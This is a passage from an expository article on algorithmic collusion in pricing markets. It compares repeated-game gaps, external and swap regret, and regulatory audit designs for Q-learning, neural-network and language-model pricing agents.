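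Even trying the undercut might not help. Suppose the agent charges 1.603 once and earns 0.353. It then moves the entry towards 0.353 plus 0.95 times the highest entry in the next row. That row is also out of date, and if its highest entry is 6.00, the target is only 6.05. The agent therefore lowers its estimate of the undercut from 6.20 to 6.18. To find the profitable plan, it would have to learn good values for the whole chain of states after an undercut, which it rarely visits once exploration has faded.

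Theory and experiments both give this account some support. In *Learning to Charge More*, agents stay at the collusive price because they never update their entries for deviating from it. The same paper cites experiments by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which agents priced competitively when the algorithm also updated the entries for prices it had not charged, using the profit each would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the agents in these experiments maximized only current profit, so the result may not carry over fully to agents that also value future profit.

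They also tested their prediction that having more prices to choose from would weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration covers less of the table. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. They offer self-confirming equilibrium as an interpretation rather than a theorem, and the experiments don't directly show what the agents' tables contained for the profitable deviations. But this interpretation explains how prices can be stable, high and far from a Nash equilibrium at once.

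High prices without threats can also have causes other than mistakes like these. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* attributes some high prices to the commitment a firm makes when it deploys an algorithm, in which case the firm may have chosen its algorithm well. The tables in the 1,024 pairs are a clearer case of poor optimisation, because almost every agent had a better rule available against the partner it had trained with.

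### Neural networks and trading agents

Other studies report much smaller gains, or none, but they tested fewer deviations. Frick trained 100 pairs of neural-network agents in the standard duopoly for 50,000 periods. A neural network needs less experience than a table because it also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices when it learns about one price. The profit index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60.

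Frick forced each agent to undercut for one period. The undercut was unprofitable in 36% of cases, compared with 92% for the Q-learning agents. When it was profitable, the gain was usually tiny. In about a fifth of the runs with profitable undercuts, prices still dropped and then recovered, so a rival can visibly retaliate without making the undercut unprofitable.

The tiny gains are weak evidence that the agents were near an equilibrium. A profit index of 0.30 corresponds to both firms charging about 1.56. That price is only moderately high, so a firm's best undercut gains it less than 1% of one period's profit, even if its rival doesn't respond. Frick did not compute the best deviation over the whole future, so the full gap for these agents is unknown.

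Frick mentions a second algorithm, PPO, which raised the profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Two such agents would have a large gap, because if both charge 1.74, which gives an index of 0.80, either could earn 7.7% more in every period by charging about 1.59.

The strongest evidence that learned retaliation can work comes from a different market. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, gave two agents 100 units each of the same asset to sell within ten periods. Every sale pushes the price down for both, so each agent gains by selling before the other, but both do better if both sell slowly. In all ten pairs they trained, both agents had lower trading costs than in the competitive benchmark.

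To find a tempting deviation, Koulouris and Campajola trained a new agent against the average selling schedule, which was held fixed. The new agent found a cheaper schedule in every run. They then returned to the original pairs and forced one agent to make the first trade of that schedule before resuming its own policy. The other agent retaliated by selling faster over the next four periods, and in all 10,000 paired tests this cost the first agent more than it had saved.

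That number overstates the evidence. It comes from ten pairs, two roles and 500 repetitions, and the repetitions were nearly identical because the agents no longer explored and the market had almost no random noise. The result therefore rests on 20 cases, though all of them agreed. More seriously, the test changed only the first trade. Deviations of this kind failed against 92% of the Q-learning pairs, although the best deviation gained 17.5%. Koulouris and Campajola did not run the harder test of training a new agent against a partner that could retaliate.

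They also found that the retaliating agent could have earned more with a milder response, so these policies would not be subgame perfect even if the retaliation deterred every deviation.

### Language models and a short list of strategies

Nobody can tabulate what a language model would do after every history, so one alternative is to have each firm choose from a short list of complete strategies. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, did this in a meta-game, where each firm chooses which agent to deploy. They gave language-model agents different records of earlier play and different strategic advice. From 24 combinations they selected six, all using GPT5-mini, and let them compete for 50 periods in the standard duopoly with four possible prices.

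Two of the six strategies formed equilibria in which both firms earned close to the monopoly profit. One agent had seen a record of play against tit-for-tat, a program that copies its opponent's last move, and was advised to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had seen a record of play against a collusive Q-learning agent that was hard to exploit, and had no advice. A firm that switched to one of the remaining four strategies would have lost 0.047 to 0.059 per period, roughly half the difference between monopoly and competitive profit.

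The collusive strategies in this game have a gap of zero, but a firm has only five deviations to choose from, and a program that simply undercuts its rival by one step is not one of them. Adding a strategy can change the equilibria, as Luo and colleagues' other results show. They built a similar game with agents based on UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has tried less often, and again found highly collusive equilibria. When they added one Q-learning agent that started from a random table, it became part of the equilibria. Most trained Q-learning agents could exploit this weak agent, but it was a best response to most of the UCB agents.

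The language-model result shows that a firm choosing among plausible, ready-made agents might have a good reason to pick a collusive one. For a company that buys its pricing software, a comparison with those agents may be more relevant than a comparison with the best of 15²²⁵ rules. The result is much weaker evidence that the agents would resist a competitor who set out to exploit them.

### Does a large gap mean that high prices won't last?

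The gap does not measure how fragile high prices are, because a profitable deviation threatens them only if some firm looks for it. The five pairs of Q-learning agents trained under the original stopping rule had kept the same preferred prices for 100,000 periods, although the best deviation would have gained them 10.4%.

A small gap doesn't guarantee that high prices will last, either. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market where N firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest firm gets all the customers. The firms' AI agents start in an approximate equilibrium with a price of 1. Over T periods, no firm can gain more than about 1/T per period by changing its strategy, so the gap is almost zero in a long market. Then one firm replaces its agent with a person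 who sets prices by a "no-regret" method, which eventually earns at least as much per period as the best single fixed price would have.

This firm has nothing to gain by leaving, but it might leave because it distrusts the software or fears a regulator. The price then depends on how the other agents respond. The table gives this price for ten firms in a long market with finely spaced prices.

| Response of the other agents | Price after one firm leaves |
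|---|---|
| All charge 0 permanently | 0 |
| All charge 0.10 permanently | 0.10 |
| One of them draws its price from a carefully chosen distribution | 0.33 |
| All keep charging 1, because the firm that left was already undercutting them with their tolerance | nearly 1 |

All four arrangements begin with almost the same gap and a price at or very near 1. We can't predict the later prices from the gap, because it measures only whether a firm would want to leave the arrangement.

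Collina and colleagues prove that the last row is a special case. If the firm that leaves was earning no more than the median firm, the price can't stay above a constant multiple of (ln N + 1)/N. The third row equals this expression, which is 0.85 for two firms, so a duopoly might hardly be affected. If M firms leave, the price falls to at most about M/e^(M−1), which is 0.41 for three firms and 0.09 for five, whatever strategies the remaining agents use. These bounds assume that the remaining agents keep their old strategies. If they can form a new equilibrium that accounts for the defector, the price can stay close to 1 for any number of firms.

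Experiments with language models also suggest that markups depend on the mix of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was impatient, to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices, and to 2% when a patient agent faced a frozen Q-learning agent. It was still 21% when a larger language model was paired with a smaller one. The study did not measure what any agent could have gained by deviating, so it can't show whether the pairs with lower markups had larger gaps.

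### The missing control group

All the large gaps reported so far come from agents with high prices. Interpreting them requires a comparison with agents that learned in the same way but ended up at competitive prices, which none of these studies reports. If the gap in those agents is close to zero, a gap of 17.5% suggests that the high-price agents are unusual. If it is also around 17.5%, the figure only reflects how badly Q-learning agents optimise.

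A pair of agents at the Nash price has no one-period gap, but its repeated-game gap may still be large. The repeated-game gap also depends on how the rival would react to prices it has rarely encountered, and there is no more reason to expect sensible reactions from an agent that has settled at the Nash price than from one that has settled at a high price.

The accidental reaction described earlier shows how large the effect could be. Suppose both agents charge the Nash price of 1.473, but one agent's table sets a price of 1.925 after any period in which its rival charged 1.60. The rival could then raise its discounted profit by 78% by charging 1.60 permanently. When both agents charged 1.775, the same flaw let the rival raise its discounted profit by only 26%. The competing pair would have the larger gap, partly because its agents earn less before the rival deviates.

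Frick comes closest to a control by repeating the forced undercut at several points during training. After 10,000 periods, prices were still near the Nash level. The gains in the table are shares of one period's profit.

| Periods of training | Median gain | Mean gain | Undercuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 10% | 41% |
| 20,000 | 0.42% | 11% | 32% |
| 30,000 | 0.71% | 22% | 29% |
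| 40,000 | 0.59% | 8.5% | 31% |
| 50,000 | 0.29% | 6% | 36% |

The undercut failed slightly more often when prices were near the competitive level than at the end of training, although the difference is within the margin of error. An auditor who saw only the last column could not tell which agents were pricing high. But agents in the middle of training are not the same as agents that have finished learning to price competitively, and a single undercut is again a narrow test. Frick also finds a weak positive correlation (0.20) between passing the test and earning high profits, so among these agents a profitable undercut was, if anything, a sign of lower profits.

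Luo and colleagues provide another partial comparison. They computed a best response to each of their Q-learning policies and grouped the policies by how much they earned against it. With four prices, the policies fell into three clusters. Some priced competitively and were hard to exploit, others colluded with their training partner but did badly against a best response, and a third group kept colluding even with an opponent playing its best response. This suggests that competitive learners are less vulnerable than naive colluders, at least when the Q-table is small enough to learn well. However, the clusters are based on what each policy earns against a best response, while the gap is what the opponent gains by switching to that response. The two can differ widely in a market that isn't zero-sum.

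The third group also complicates any simple rule. If some colluders are hard to exploit and others easy, the gap may separate good learners from bad ones within each price level but still be a poor indicator of whether a given pair is colluding. A large repeated-game gap is therefore evidence of poor optimisation, but we can't use it to classify an agent's conduct without a control group.

The comparison would not take much work. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published the tables behind their figures, including those of the agents that priced near the Nash level when matched with new opponents, so anyone could run the same dynamic programming on the re-matched pairs. But because those agents did not learn against each other, a better control would be new pairs trained together under a rule that leads to competitive prices, such as one that also updates the entries for prices the agent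 did not charge.

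## Would a test of regret separate collusion from competition better?

A trained agent's repeated-game gap depends partly on how its frozen rival would react to prices the rival has rarely encountered, and such agents behave most erratically at those prices. Regret avoids this problem because it uses only the prices the firms actually charged. A firm's regret is the extra profit per period it would have earned by changing its own prices in some systematic way while its rivals charged what they did.

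Suppose a firm charged pₜ in period t and its rival charged rₜ, and let u(p, r) be the firm's profit when it charges p and its rival charges r. Over T periods,

external regret = max over p of (1/T) × Σₜ [u(p, rₜ) − u(pₜ, rₜ)]

swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [u(σ(pₜ), rₜ) − u(pₜ, rₜ)]

External regret compares the firm's record with the best single price it could have charged throughout. In swap regret, σ gives a replacement for each price the firm used. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every price with a single price is also a swap.

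If prices never change, both measures equal the one-period gap. Two firms that charge 1.925 in every period of the standard duopoly each have a regret of 0.074 per period, or 22% of profit. When prices vary, regret is more lenient than the average one-period gap, which compares the firm with one that always knew its rival's next price. Regret also avoids some of the false alarms caused by experimentation. A firm that loses 26% of its profit for 10,000 periods while its software experiments loses only about 0.3% of its profit over a million periods.

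A regret test is harder to pass than a test of one fixed adjustment. In the earlier example, two firms that both charged 1.60 half the time and 1.30 otherwise passed a test that cut every price by 2%. Their swap regret is 0.0073 per period, or 3.5% of profit, because a swap can lower 1.60 to 1.528 and raise 1.30 to 1.405.

Allowing a separate replacement for each price also accounts for private information. A hotel that charges more on weekdays reveals through its prices that it has information about demand. If its swap regret is zero, it has made the best use of the information its prices reveal. Hartline and colleagues, who call this measure "calibrated regret", consider this essential because competing hotels will all raise their prices on busy days, which should not count as collusion.

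*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret, which means that average swap regret falls to zero as the record lengthens. A firm can achieve this whatever its rivals do. One standard method runs a separate learning algorithm for each price, which searches for a better price to charge in the periods when the firm used that one. With k prices and n periods, a version of this method keeps average swap regret below 2h√(k ln k/n), where h is the highest possible profit in a period. For 15 prices and a million periods, the bound is 1.3% of h. This assumes that the firm can work out what every price would have earned.

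### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Each kind of regret corresponds to an equilibrium concept that is looser than Nash equilibrium. Both concepts can be described with a mediator who draws a pair of prices from a distribution that both firms know, and privately tells each firm its own price. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither firm expects to earn more by charging a different price after hearing its own. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither firm expects to earn more by committing to a single price before hearing anything.

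This applies to a record of play if the mediator picks a past period at random and tells each firm the price it charged in that period. Hartline shows that the record is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no firm has swap regret, and a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no firm has external regret.

Both sets contain every Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In a Nash equilibrium the firms choose independently, so a firm learns nothing about its rival's price from the price recommended to it. Each price it might be recommended is a best reply, so it has no reason to depart from the recommendation before or after hearing it. The sets can also contain other outcomes, in which the firms' prices are correlated.

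Learning doesn't always remove these extra outcomes. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that when a learner without swap regret meets an opponent that adjusts gradually, there are games in which their record of play stays a fixed distance from every Nash equilibrium. In a simplified example, a learner has three actions with payoffs of ½, −1 and 0 in the first half of the game and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. No single action averages more than 0, but a learner without swap regret must average at least ¼, because it must switch from the first action to the second soon enough after the payoffs change. Its choices therefore carry valuable information about its opponent. Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue that laws against all implicit exchange of information between algorithms would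 rule out the kind of learning that finds competitive prices.

An auditor needs to know whether the extra outcomes in a pricing game include high prices, and that depends on which of the two kinds of regret the test uses.

### High prices without external regret

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that firms with no external regret can charge arbitrarily high prices. Their market has logit demand, zero production costs and a Nash price of 2. Every customer must buy from one of the two firms, so the firms could collude to raise their prices without limit.

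In Nisan and Zerah's construction, both firms charge the same price in every period, a low L in most and a much higher H in the rest. The share of low-price periods is H/(L + H), so both kinds of period contribute equally to profit. The table applies their formulas to L = 3 and H = 21.

| Price both firms charge | Share of periods | Profit from matching | Profit from always charging 18.16 | Profit from the best swap |
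|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7/8 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.56 |
| 21 | 1/8 | 10.50 | 17.16 | 17.16 |
| Average | | 2.63 | 2.14 | 3.51 |

The best single price, 18.16, earns less than matching did, because a firm that always charged a high price would sell almost nothing in the low-price periods, and one that always charged a low price would miss most of the profit in the others. Neither firm therefore has any external regret, although both always charge well above the Nash price. But each has a swap regret of 0.88, a third of its profit, because it could have earned that much more by charging 2.56 whenever it charged 3 and 18.16 whenever it charged 21. If 3 and 21 were the only prices available, a firm without external regret would have no swap regret either. The low price in such an example can be as high as one likes, provided the high price is far enough above it.

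This shows what low external regret permits, not how ordinary software is likely to behave. Nisan and Zerah also ran two common no-regret learners, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, in the standard duopoly for a million periods. Both converged to the Nash price. Multiplicative weights gradually shifts probability towards prices that have earned more. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each price's past earnings and picks the price with the highest total.

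The construction also fails in the standard duopoly, where customers can leave the market. Suppose the two firms always charge the same price as each other and never go below 1.473. Either firm would have earned more by always charging the lowest price in their pattern. Its profit would have been the same when its rival charged that price and higher whenever its rival charged more. Even at 1.473, a firm earns 0.368 against a rival at 1.925, compared with 0.337 from matching. Matching works in Nisan and Zerah's market only because the profit from a shared high price has no upper limit.

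In a less extreme market, private information can still keep a test of external regret from detecting high prices. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, each buyer's values for two products are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 0.10 and would charge about 0.50 under competition. Firm 2 has a unit cost of 0.20 and would charge about 0.55. Instead, firm 2 always charges 0.66. Firm 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

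Firm 1 earns 0.1780 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.1773 it would have earned from the best single price, 0.52, so its external regret is just below zero. Yet it would earn 11% more if it kept the discount but replaced 0.66 with 0.52. External regret does not reflect this possible gain because the profit from recognising poorer buyers offsets the profit lost by not competing for the others.

More competitors reduce the problem. Collina and colleagues cite Nadav and Piliouras (2010), who showed that if the cheapest seller takes all the customers and every seller uses a no-regret strategy, the price tends towards the competitive level as the number of sellers grows.

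### A learner facing a planner

These loopholes close when both firms have no swap regret. If only one firm has no swap regret, prices can still be close to the monopoly level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* studies two firms that sell identical products, have no production costs, and set prices between 0 and 1. The cheaper firm gets the customer, so competition would push the price almost to zero. One firm, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm. The other, the planner, draws its price from the same distribution in every period, whatever the learner does.

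Suppose the planner picks prices uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The learner does best by charging about 0.50, which wins half the time and earns it 0.25 per period on average. The planner wins when its own price is below 0.50 and earns an average of 0.125 per period. Customers pay 0.375 on average, even though the planner is only pricing at random.

A planner that chooses its distribution well does much better. In the paper's numerical results, each firm earns about 1/e, or 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74. If prices are continuous, the planner can achieve this by pricing above p with probability 1/(e × p) for every p between 0.37 and 1. A learner that charges any p in that range then earns p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e, or about 0.37. By shifting a little probability, the planner can make a price just below 1 slightly more profitable for the learner than any other. The learner settles there,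 and the planner, which undercuts it about 63% of the time, also earns about 0.37.

Neither firm makes a threat, and there is also almost no gap in the meta-game of choosing algorithms. The learner can't gain much by switching algorithms, because its rival's prices come from a fixed distribution and a no-regret learner earns nearly the most that anyone can against one. The planner can't gain much either if the learner has no swap regret. An earlier theorem by Deng, Schneider and Sivan shows that no strategy against such a learner earns noticeably more per period than the best fixed distribution. In that case the two algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the most that either firm could gain per period by switching shrinks to zero as the number of periods grows.

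The planner's part of this argument can fail if the learner has only low external regret. Many such learners follow long-run averages, so a rival can make one price look good for a while and then change its behaviour, and the old results will keep the learner at that price too long. A learner without swap regret keeps a separate record for each price, so a rival can't mislead it this way for long.

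One-period regret gives a very different result. The learner charged almost 1, so the planner could have earned almost 1 per period by always undercutting it slightly. It earned 0.37, so its external regret is about 0.6. The learner's regret is close to zero. A regret test would flag the planner and clear the learner, although both earn the same and customers pay both of them high prices. But if the planner had undercut in every period, the learner would have lowered its price. The planner's regret is high because its strategy takes this into account.

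### How repeated elimination brings prices down

Nisan and Zerah prove that prices in the logit duopoly end up near the Nash price when both firms use learners without swap regret. Their proof covers a larger class, which they call domination-avoiding learners. In the long run, these learners almost never charge an empirically dominated price, meaning a price for which some other price would have earned more in almost every period so far.

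Any learner that guarantees vanishing swap regret qualifies. If it kept charging a price that another price almost always beat, it would have swap regret, because charging the other price instead would have raised its profit. Low external regret isn't enough. In the table above, both firms charge 21 in an eighth of all periods, even though 18.16 earns more whether the rival charges 3 or 21.

The standard duopoly with its 15 prices shows how the proof works. The highest price is 1.970. If both firms charge it, each earns 0.336, but a firm that alone moved down one step to 1.931 would earn 0.356. A firm also earns more at 1.931 than at 1.970 if its rival charges any lower price, so both learners eventually abandon 1.970. The highest price still in use is then 1.931, and the same comparison applies to it and the next price down.

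| Highest price still in use | Profit if both firms charge it | Profit from moving one step down |
|---|---|---|
| 1.970 | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| 1.738 | 0.314 | 0.324 |
| 1.544 | 0.2517 | 0.2533 |
| 1.505 | 0.2363 | 0.2362 |

High prices drop out in order, starting with the highest. A price of 1.660 is almost the best reply to 1.925, so a learner has good reason to keep it while its rival still charges that much. Once the rival has given up the highest prices, the learner no longer has that reason, and 1.660 drops out too. The process stops at 1.505, where a lower price no longer raises profit. At the low end, 1.466 always earns more than the lowest price, 1.428. Only 1.466 and 1.505 remain, one on each side of the Nash price of 1.473.

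Nisan and Zerah's general guarantee is that prices end within two grid steps of the Nash price, which is about 0.08 here. It holds under these conditions:

- There are two firms with the same costs and product quality, and demand is logit.
- The firms choose from a finite list of prices that extends to both sides of the Nash price.
- Both firms use domination-avoiding learners.

The guarantee concerns the share of periods in a very long record and doesn't say how quickly prices fall.

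*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* had already proved a similar result for mean-based learners, which avoid prices with a poor average record. In its experiments with UCB, which is not mean-based, prices stayed high when both firms used the same version of UCB but fell quickly to the Nash level when the firms used different algorithms. The effect of UCB was much smaller with more than three sellers.

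### The price of ignoring rivals' reactions

Because they value future profit, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents are not domination-avoiding. An agent may pass up a price cut because the cut leads to a state with low profits, and a domination-avoiding learner can't do that for long. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will fall outside the class. They also show that memory of past prices alone does not put an agent outside it. A firm could run a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of the 225 states, and the combination would still be domination-avoiding.

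For the same reason, a regret test classifies firms as colluding when the repeated-game gap does not. Suppose two firms use grim trigger and charge 1.925 for 100 periods. Each firm's regret is 0.074 per period, or 7.4 in total. Yet a firm that had undercut its rival in the first period would have triggered the punishment and ended up about 11 worse off. Regret misses this loss because it holds the rival's price fixed at 1.925, although the rival would have lowered its price in response.

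A third measure, policy regret, compares a firm's profit with what it would have earned under a different fixed policy if its rivals had responded to the change. Like the repeated-game gap, it accounts for rivals' reactions, and it has the same weakness. Hartline and colleagues cite a proof that learning without policy regret can produce all the correlated equilibria and other outcomes too. They consider those other outcomes collusive and advise against using such learners to set prices.

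A test of one-period regret separates competitive prices from high prices better than the repeated-game gap does. But it also can't distinguish high prices sustained by strategy from those caused by poor learning, because one-period regret is the same whether a rival would punish an undercut or ignore it.

### Is foresight about rivals a form of collusion?

By Harrington's definition, a firm that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation is colluding. If a test allows for this kind of foresight, then by the folk theorem almost any cartel whose members are patient enough will pass it. For this reason, Hartline and colleagues judge a firm's price against its best reply in the stage game. In their view, a firm that prices above its best reply is at least doing something a regulator may want to prevent. They also consider the standard fair because any firm can meet it alone, using existing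 algorithms.

The main legal objection is that firms can hardly avoid thinking about their competitors. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". In 1993, the US Supreme Court said that tacit collusion was not in itself unlawful.

Another objection, an economic one, is that foresight can raise prices without any scheme of rewards and punishments. Suppose firm 1 in the standard duopoly commits to a price of 1.64 and firm 2 charges its best reply, about 1.545. Firm 1 earns 0.237, or 6% more than at the Nash price, and firm 2 earns 0.295, or 32% more. Firm 1 could earn 7% more in any one period by cutting its price to about 1.504, so it fails the regret test. It holds back because firm 2 would then cut its price too, as any competitor would. Hartline discusses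 a price leader of this kind and calls its behaviour non-competitive, but leaves open whether it is collusion. He notes that an observer can't distinguish the leader from an ignorant seller that happens to charge too much.

The objection is much more convincing for the price leader than for grim trigger. The leader's rival gives up no current profit, so only one of the two firms has regret. Under grim trigger, both firms pass up a profitable price cut in every period, each because of how the other would respond. Regret by both firms is therefore better evidence of collusion than regret by one, though two poor learners would also produce it.

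How much the dispute over foresight matters depends on what happens when a firm fails the test. Hartline and colleagues present low regret as a *sufficient* condition for non-collusion and accept that a firm may fail without colluding. If firms only use the test to clear themselves, the dispute matters less. But Hartline and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require every pricing algorithm to keep passing. The leader at 1.64 would then be breaking the rules without having threatened anyone or agreed to anything.

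## Can a regulator estimate the gap from the data it can obtain?

To enforce a rule like that, a regulator would have to measure regret in markets where it may know neither demand nor costs. The data the sellers hand over determines what it can estimate.

| What the regulator has | What it can estimate | What it must still assume or find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public prices | One-period gap or regret | Demand and cost |
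| A seller's own log of prices, price probabilities and sales | That seller's regret | A range for its cost |
| Frozen policies that answer queries | Repeated-game gap | Demand and cost |
| Code and training data | Any version, including the meta-game gap | How customers behave in the simulated market |

### Public prices only

In a sealed-bid auction, the published bids show which other bids would have won. Posted prices don't show how many customers a lower price would have attracted, so the regulator has to supply a demand curve and a cost, and the answer depends heavily on both. Suppose both firms in the standard duopoly charge the monopoly price of 1.925. With the true cost of 1 and the true μ of 0.25, the one-period gap is 22% of profit. But if the regulator believed that μ was about 0.60, meaning that customers find the two products much more different, 1.925 would be the Nash price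 and the gap would be zero. (This and the later calculations on the duopoly are again original.)

A regulator cannot estimate the repeated-game gap from the data it can obtain. If nobody has undercut, the record contains no reaction to an undercut. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that even if prices have fallen and recovered, the cause may have been a change in demand or in remaining stock.

### A seller's own log

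Hartline and colleagues designed an audit that doesn't need a demand curve, because the seller's software has already tried different prices on real customers. The audit takes five steps to estimate swap regret, the gain from replacing each price with a better one.

1. **Keep a log.** In each round, the software assigns a probability to each of k possible prices and draws one. The log records the probabilities, the price drawn and the quantity sold.
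2. **Estimate what each price would have sold.** When a price comes up, divide the quantity sold by that price's probability. In every other round, enter zero for it. For example, if a price with a probability of 2% comes up and sells 0.4 units, it counts as 20 units in that round. It comes up once in 50 rounds, so the entries average 0.4.
3. **Calculate regret at one assumed cost.** For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have raised its profit most, and add up these gains.
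4. **Vary the cost.** Repeat the calculation for every cost the regulator considers plausible, and keep the lowest regret.
5. **Add a margin of error and compare.** The margin is larger if the log is short or if some prices had very low probabilities. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus the margin is at most 2r, where r is a target the regulator has chosen.

With enough rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most r should pass with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost should fail with at least that probability. There is no guarantee for sellers that meet neither condition.

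The regulator doesn't need to see rivals' prices, because the seller's sales already reflect their effect. Demand can also change in any way from round to round, as long as raising the price would never increase sales. The seller has to keep an honest log, and Hartline and colleagues suggest that it could use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from the logged probabilities.

The cost assumption is stricter because it requires the seller's cost to stay the same throughout. If both firms' costs in the standard duopoly rise from 1 to 1.30, the competitive price rises from 1.473 to 1.736. Each firm is playing a best response the whole time, but no single cost explains both prices, so the audit would wrongly find regret.

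### How many rounds the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues give this bound on the number of rounds:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, r is the target regret, π is the lowest probability the software ever gives to any price, and α is the error rate. The seller sells at most one unit per round. With ten prices, a highest price of 1, a target of 0.05, a lowest probability of 2% and an error rate of 5%,

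T = 2 × 8.29 × 200² × 51² ≈ 1.7 billion rounds.

A seller that drew a new price every second would need about 55 years to produce enough rounds of data. A round can also be a single customer, so a very large online shop might need less time.

Even 1.7 billion rounds looks too low. The margin of error would equal r, so a seller would pass only if its estimated regret were at most r, and a seller whose true regret is exactly r would often fail by chance. Halving the margin would leave room for error in both directions, but that takes four times as many rounds. A market that is easier to measure than the worst case doesn't help much, because the margin is part of the pass rule. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about 430 million rounds.

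The experimentation also costs the seller profit. Giving each of ten prices a probability of at least 2% means choosing at random in 20% of rounds. Hartline and colleagues show that this adds at most k × π to a seller's regret when the highest price is 1. Here that maximum is 0.20, four times the target. Lowering the minimum probability to 0.2% reduces the maximum to 0.02 but raises the bound to about 170 billion rounds.

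### Prices the seller never tried

The original audit requires a seller to have tried every available price, but a shop may avoid a price for harmless reasons, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by assuming the worst about untried prices. It assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller did try, or that every customer would have bought if the seller tried no lower price. The resulting "pessimistic" regret is the highest regret consistent with the log.

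This can be harsh on a seller that doesn't experiment. Suppose a firm in the standard duopoly charges the Nash price of 1.473 in every period and sells to 47% of customers. Under the audit's assumption, it would also have sold to 47% at 1.97, which would have raised its profit from 0.223 to 0.457. The firm therefore fails the audit even though it was playing a best response.

Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller should have to produce evidence that it is competing. They prove that any audit that reliably catches sellers with lasting regret must be at least this strict about missing prices. They also show that if the software changes its behaviour slowly, a regulator can use how often each price appeared in a window of time instead of logged probabilities. How a regulator could check that the software changes slowly is an open question.

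### When the regulator doesn't know the cost

The same paper tests what happens when the regulator allows too wide a range of costs. It uses the market from the earlier example of a seller that recognises poorer buyers, but here neither firm has private information. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Each firm uses a simple Q-learning agent with no memory of past prices, which chooses among 19 prices in each of a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs, the prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65.

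Firm 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator that knew the cost would flag the firm, but one that considered 0.30 plausible would clear it. Better demand data would not solve the problem. When Hartline and colleagues used the true demand, regret was still low at an assumed cost of 0.25, because a firm with a cost of about 0.26 would do best to charge 0.60 against a rival at 0.65.

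These comparisons leave out the margin of error. If the agents spread their 1% of random choices evenly over the 19 prices, the margin after a million rounds would be about 150, in a market where the highest price is 0.95. Every seller would fail under the full pass rule. The simulation is good evidence about the effect of unknown costs, but it doesn't show that the audit works on a record of a million rounds.

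Every measure based on deviations has this weakness, because a high cost can explain why a firm passes up extra customers, as it could in the Japanese auctions. The table shows what a regulator would conclude about two firms that both charge 1.925 in the standard duopoly, where the true cost is 1.

| Assumed unit cost | Most profitable price for one firm | One-period gap, as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
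| 1.00 | 1.662 | 22% |
| 1.10 | 1.701 | 17% |
| 1.20 | 1.745 | 12% |
| 1.30 | 1.793 | 6.7% |
| 1.40 | 1.847 | 2.6% |
| 1.53 | 1.925 | 0% |

A regulator with a tolerance of 3% that considered a cost of 1.40 plausible would clear a perfect cartel. The repeated-game gap has the same problem if the two firms ignore each other's prices, because it then equals the one-period gap and disappears at the same cost.

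It may be more useful to calculate what cost would justify the seller's prices. Hartline describes a method of this kind, first developed to infer how much bidders in repeated auctions value the items. The analyst finds the combinations of value and regret that fit the data and picks the one with the lowest regret. For the cartel above, this gives a cost of 1.53. A regulator that can't measure costs precisely may still know that 1.53 is too high, or can ask the firm to justify it. Hartline and colleagues also suggest requiring pricing software from outside suppliers to log the cost each seller enters.

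### Frozen policies and code

The audit evaluates a record, not the software that produced it. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the seller ends up running the competitive algorithm, it passes the audit. To learn what the software would do in other circumstances, the regulator has to be able to query it.

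The regulator can calculate the repeated-game gap by the dynamic programming described earlier if it has both firms' frozen policies. With only firm 1's policy, it can calculate how much firm 2 could gain, but not how much firm 1 could. The policies don't contain profits, so the regulator also needs demand and cost to calculate them. It could estimate demand from sellers' logs, which would leave cost as the main unknown.

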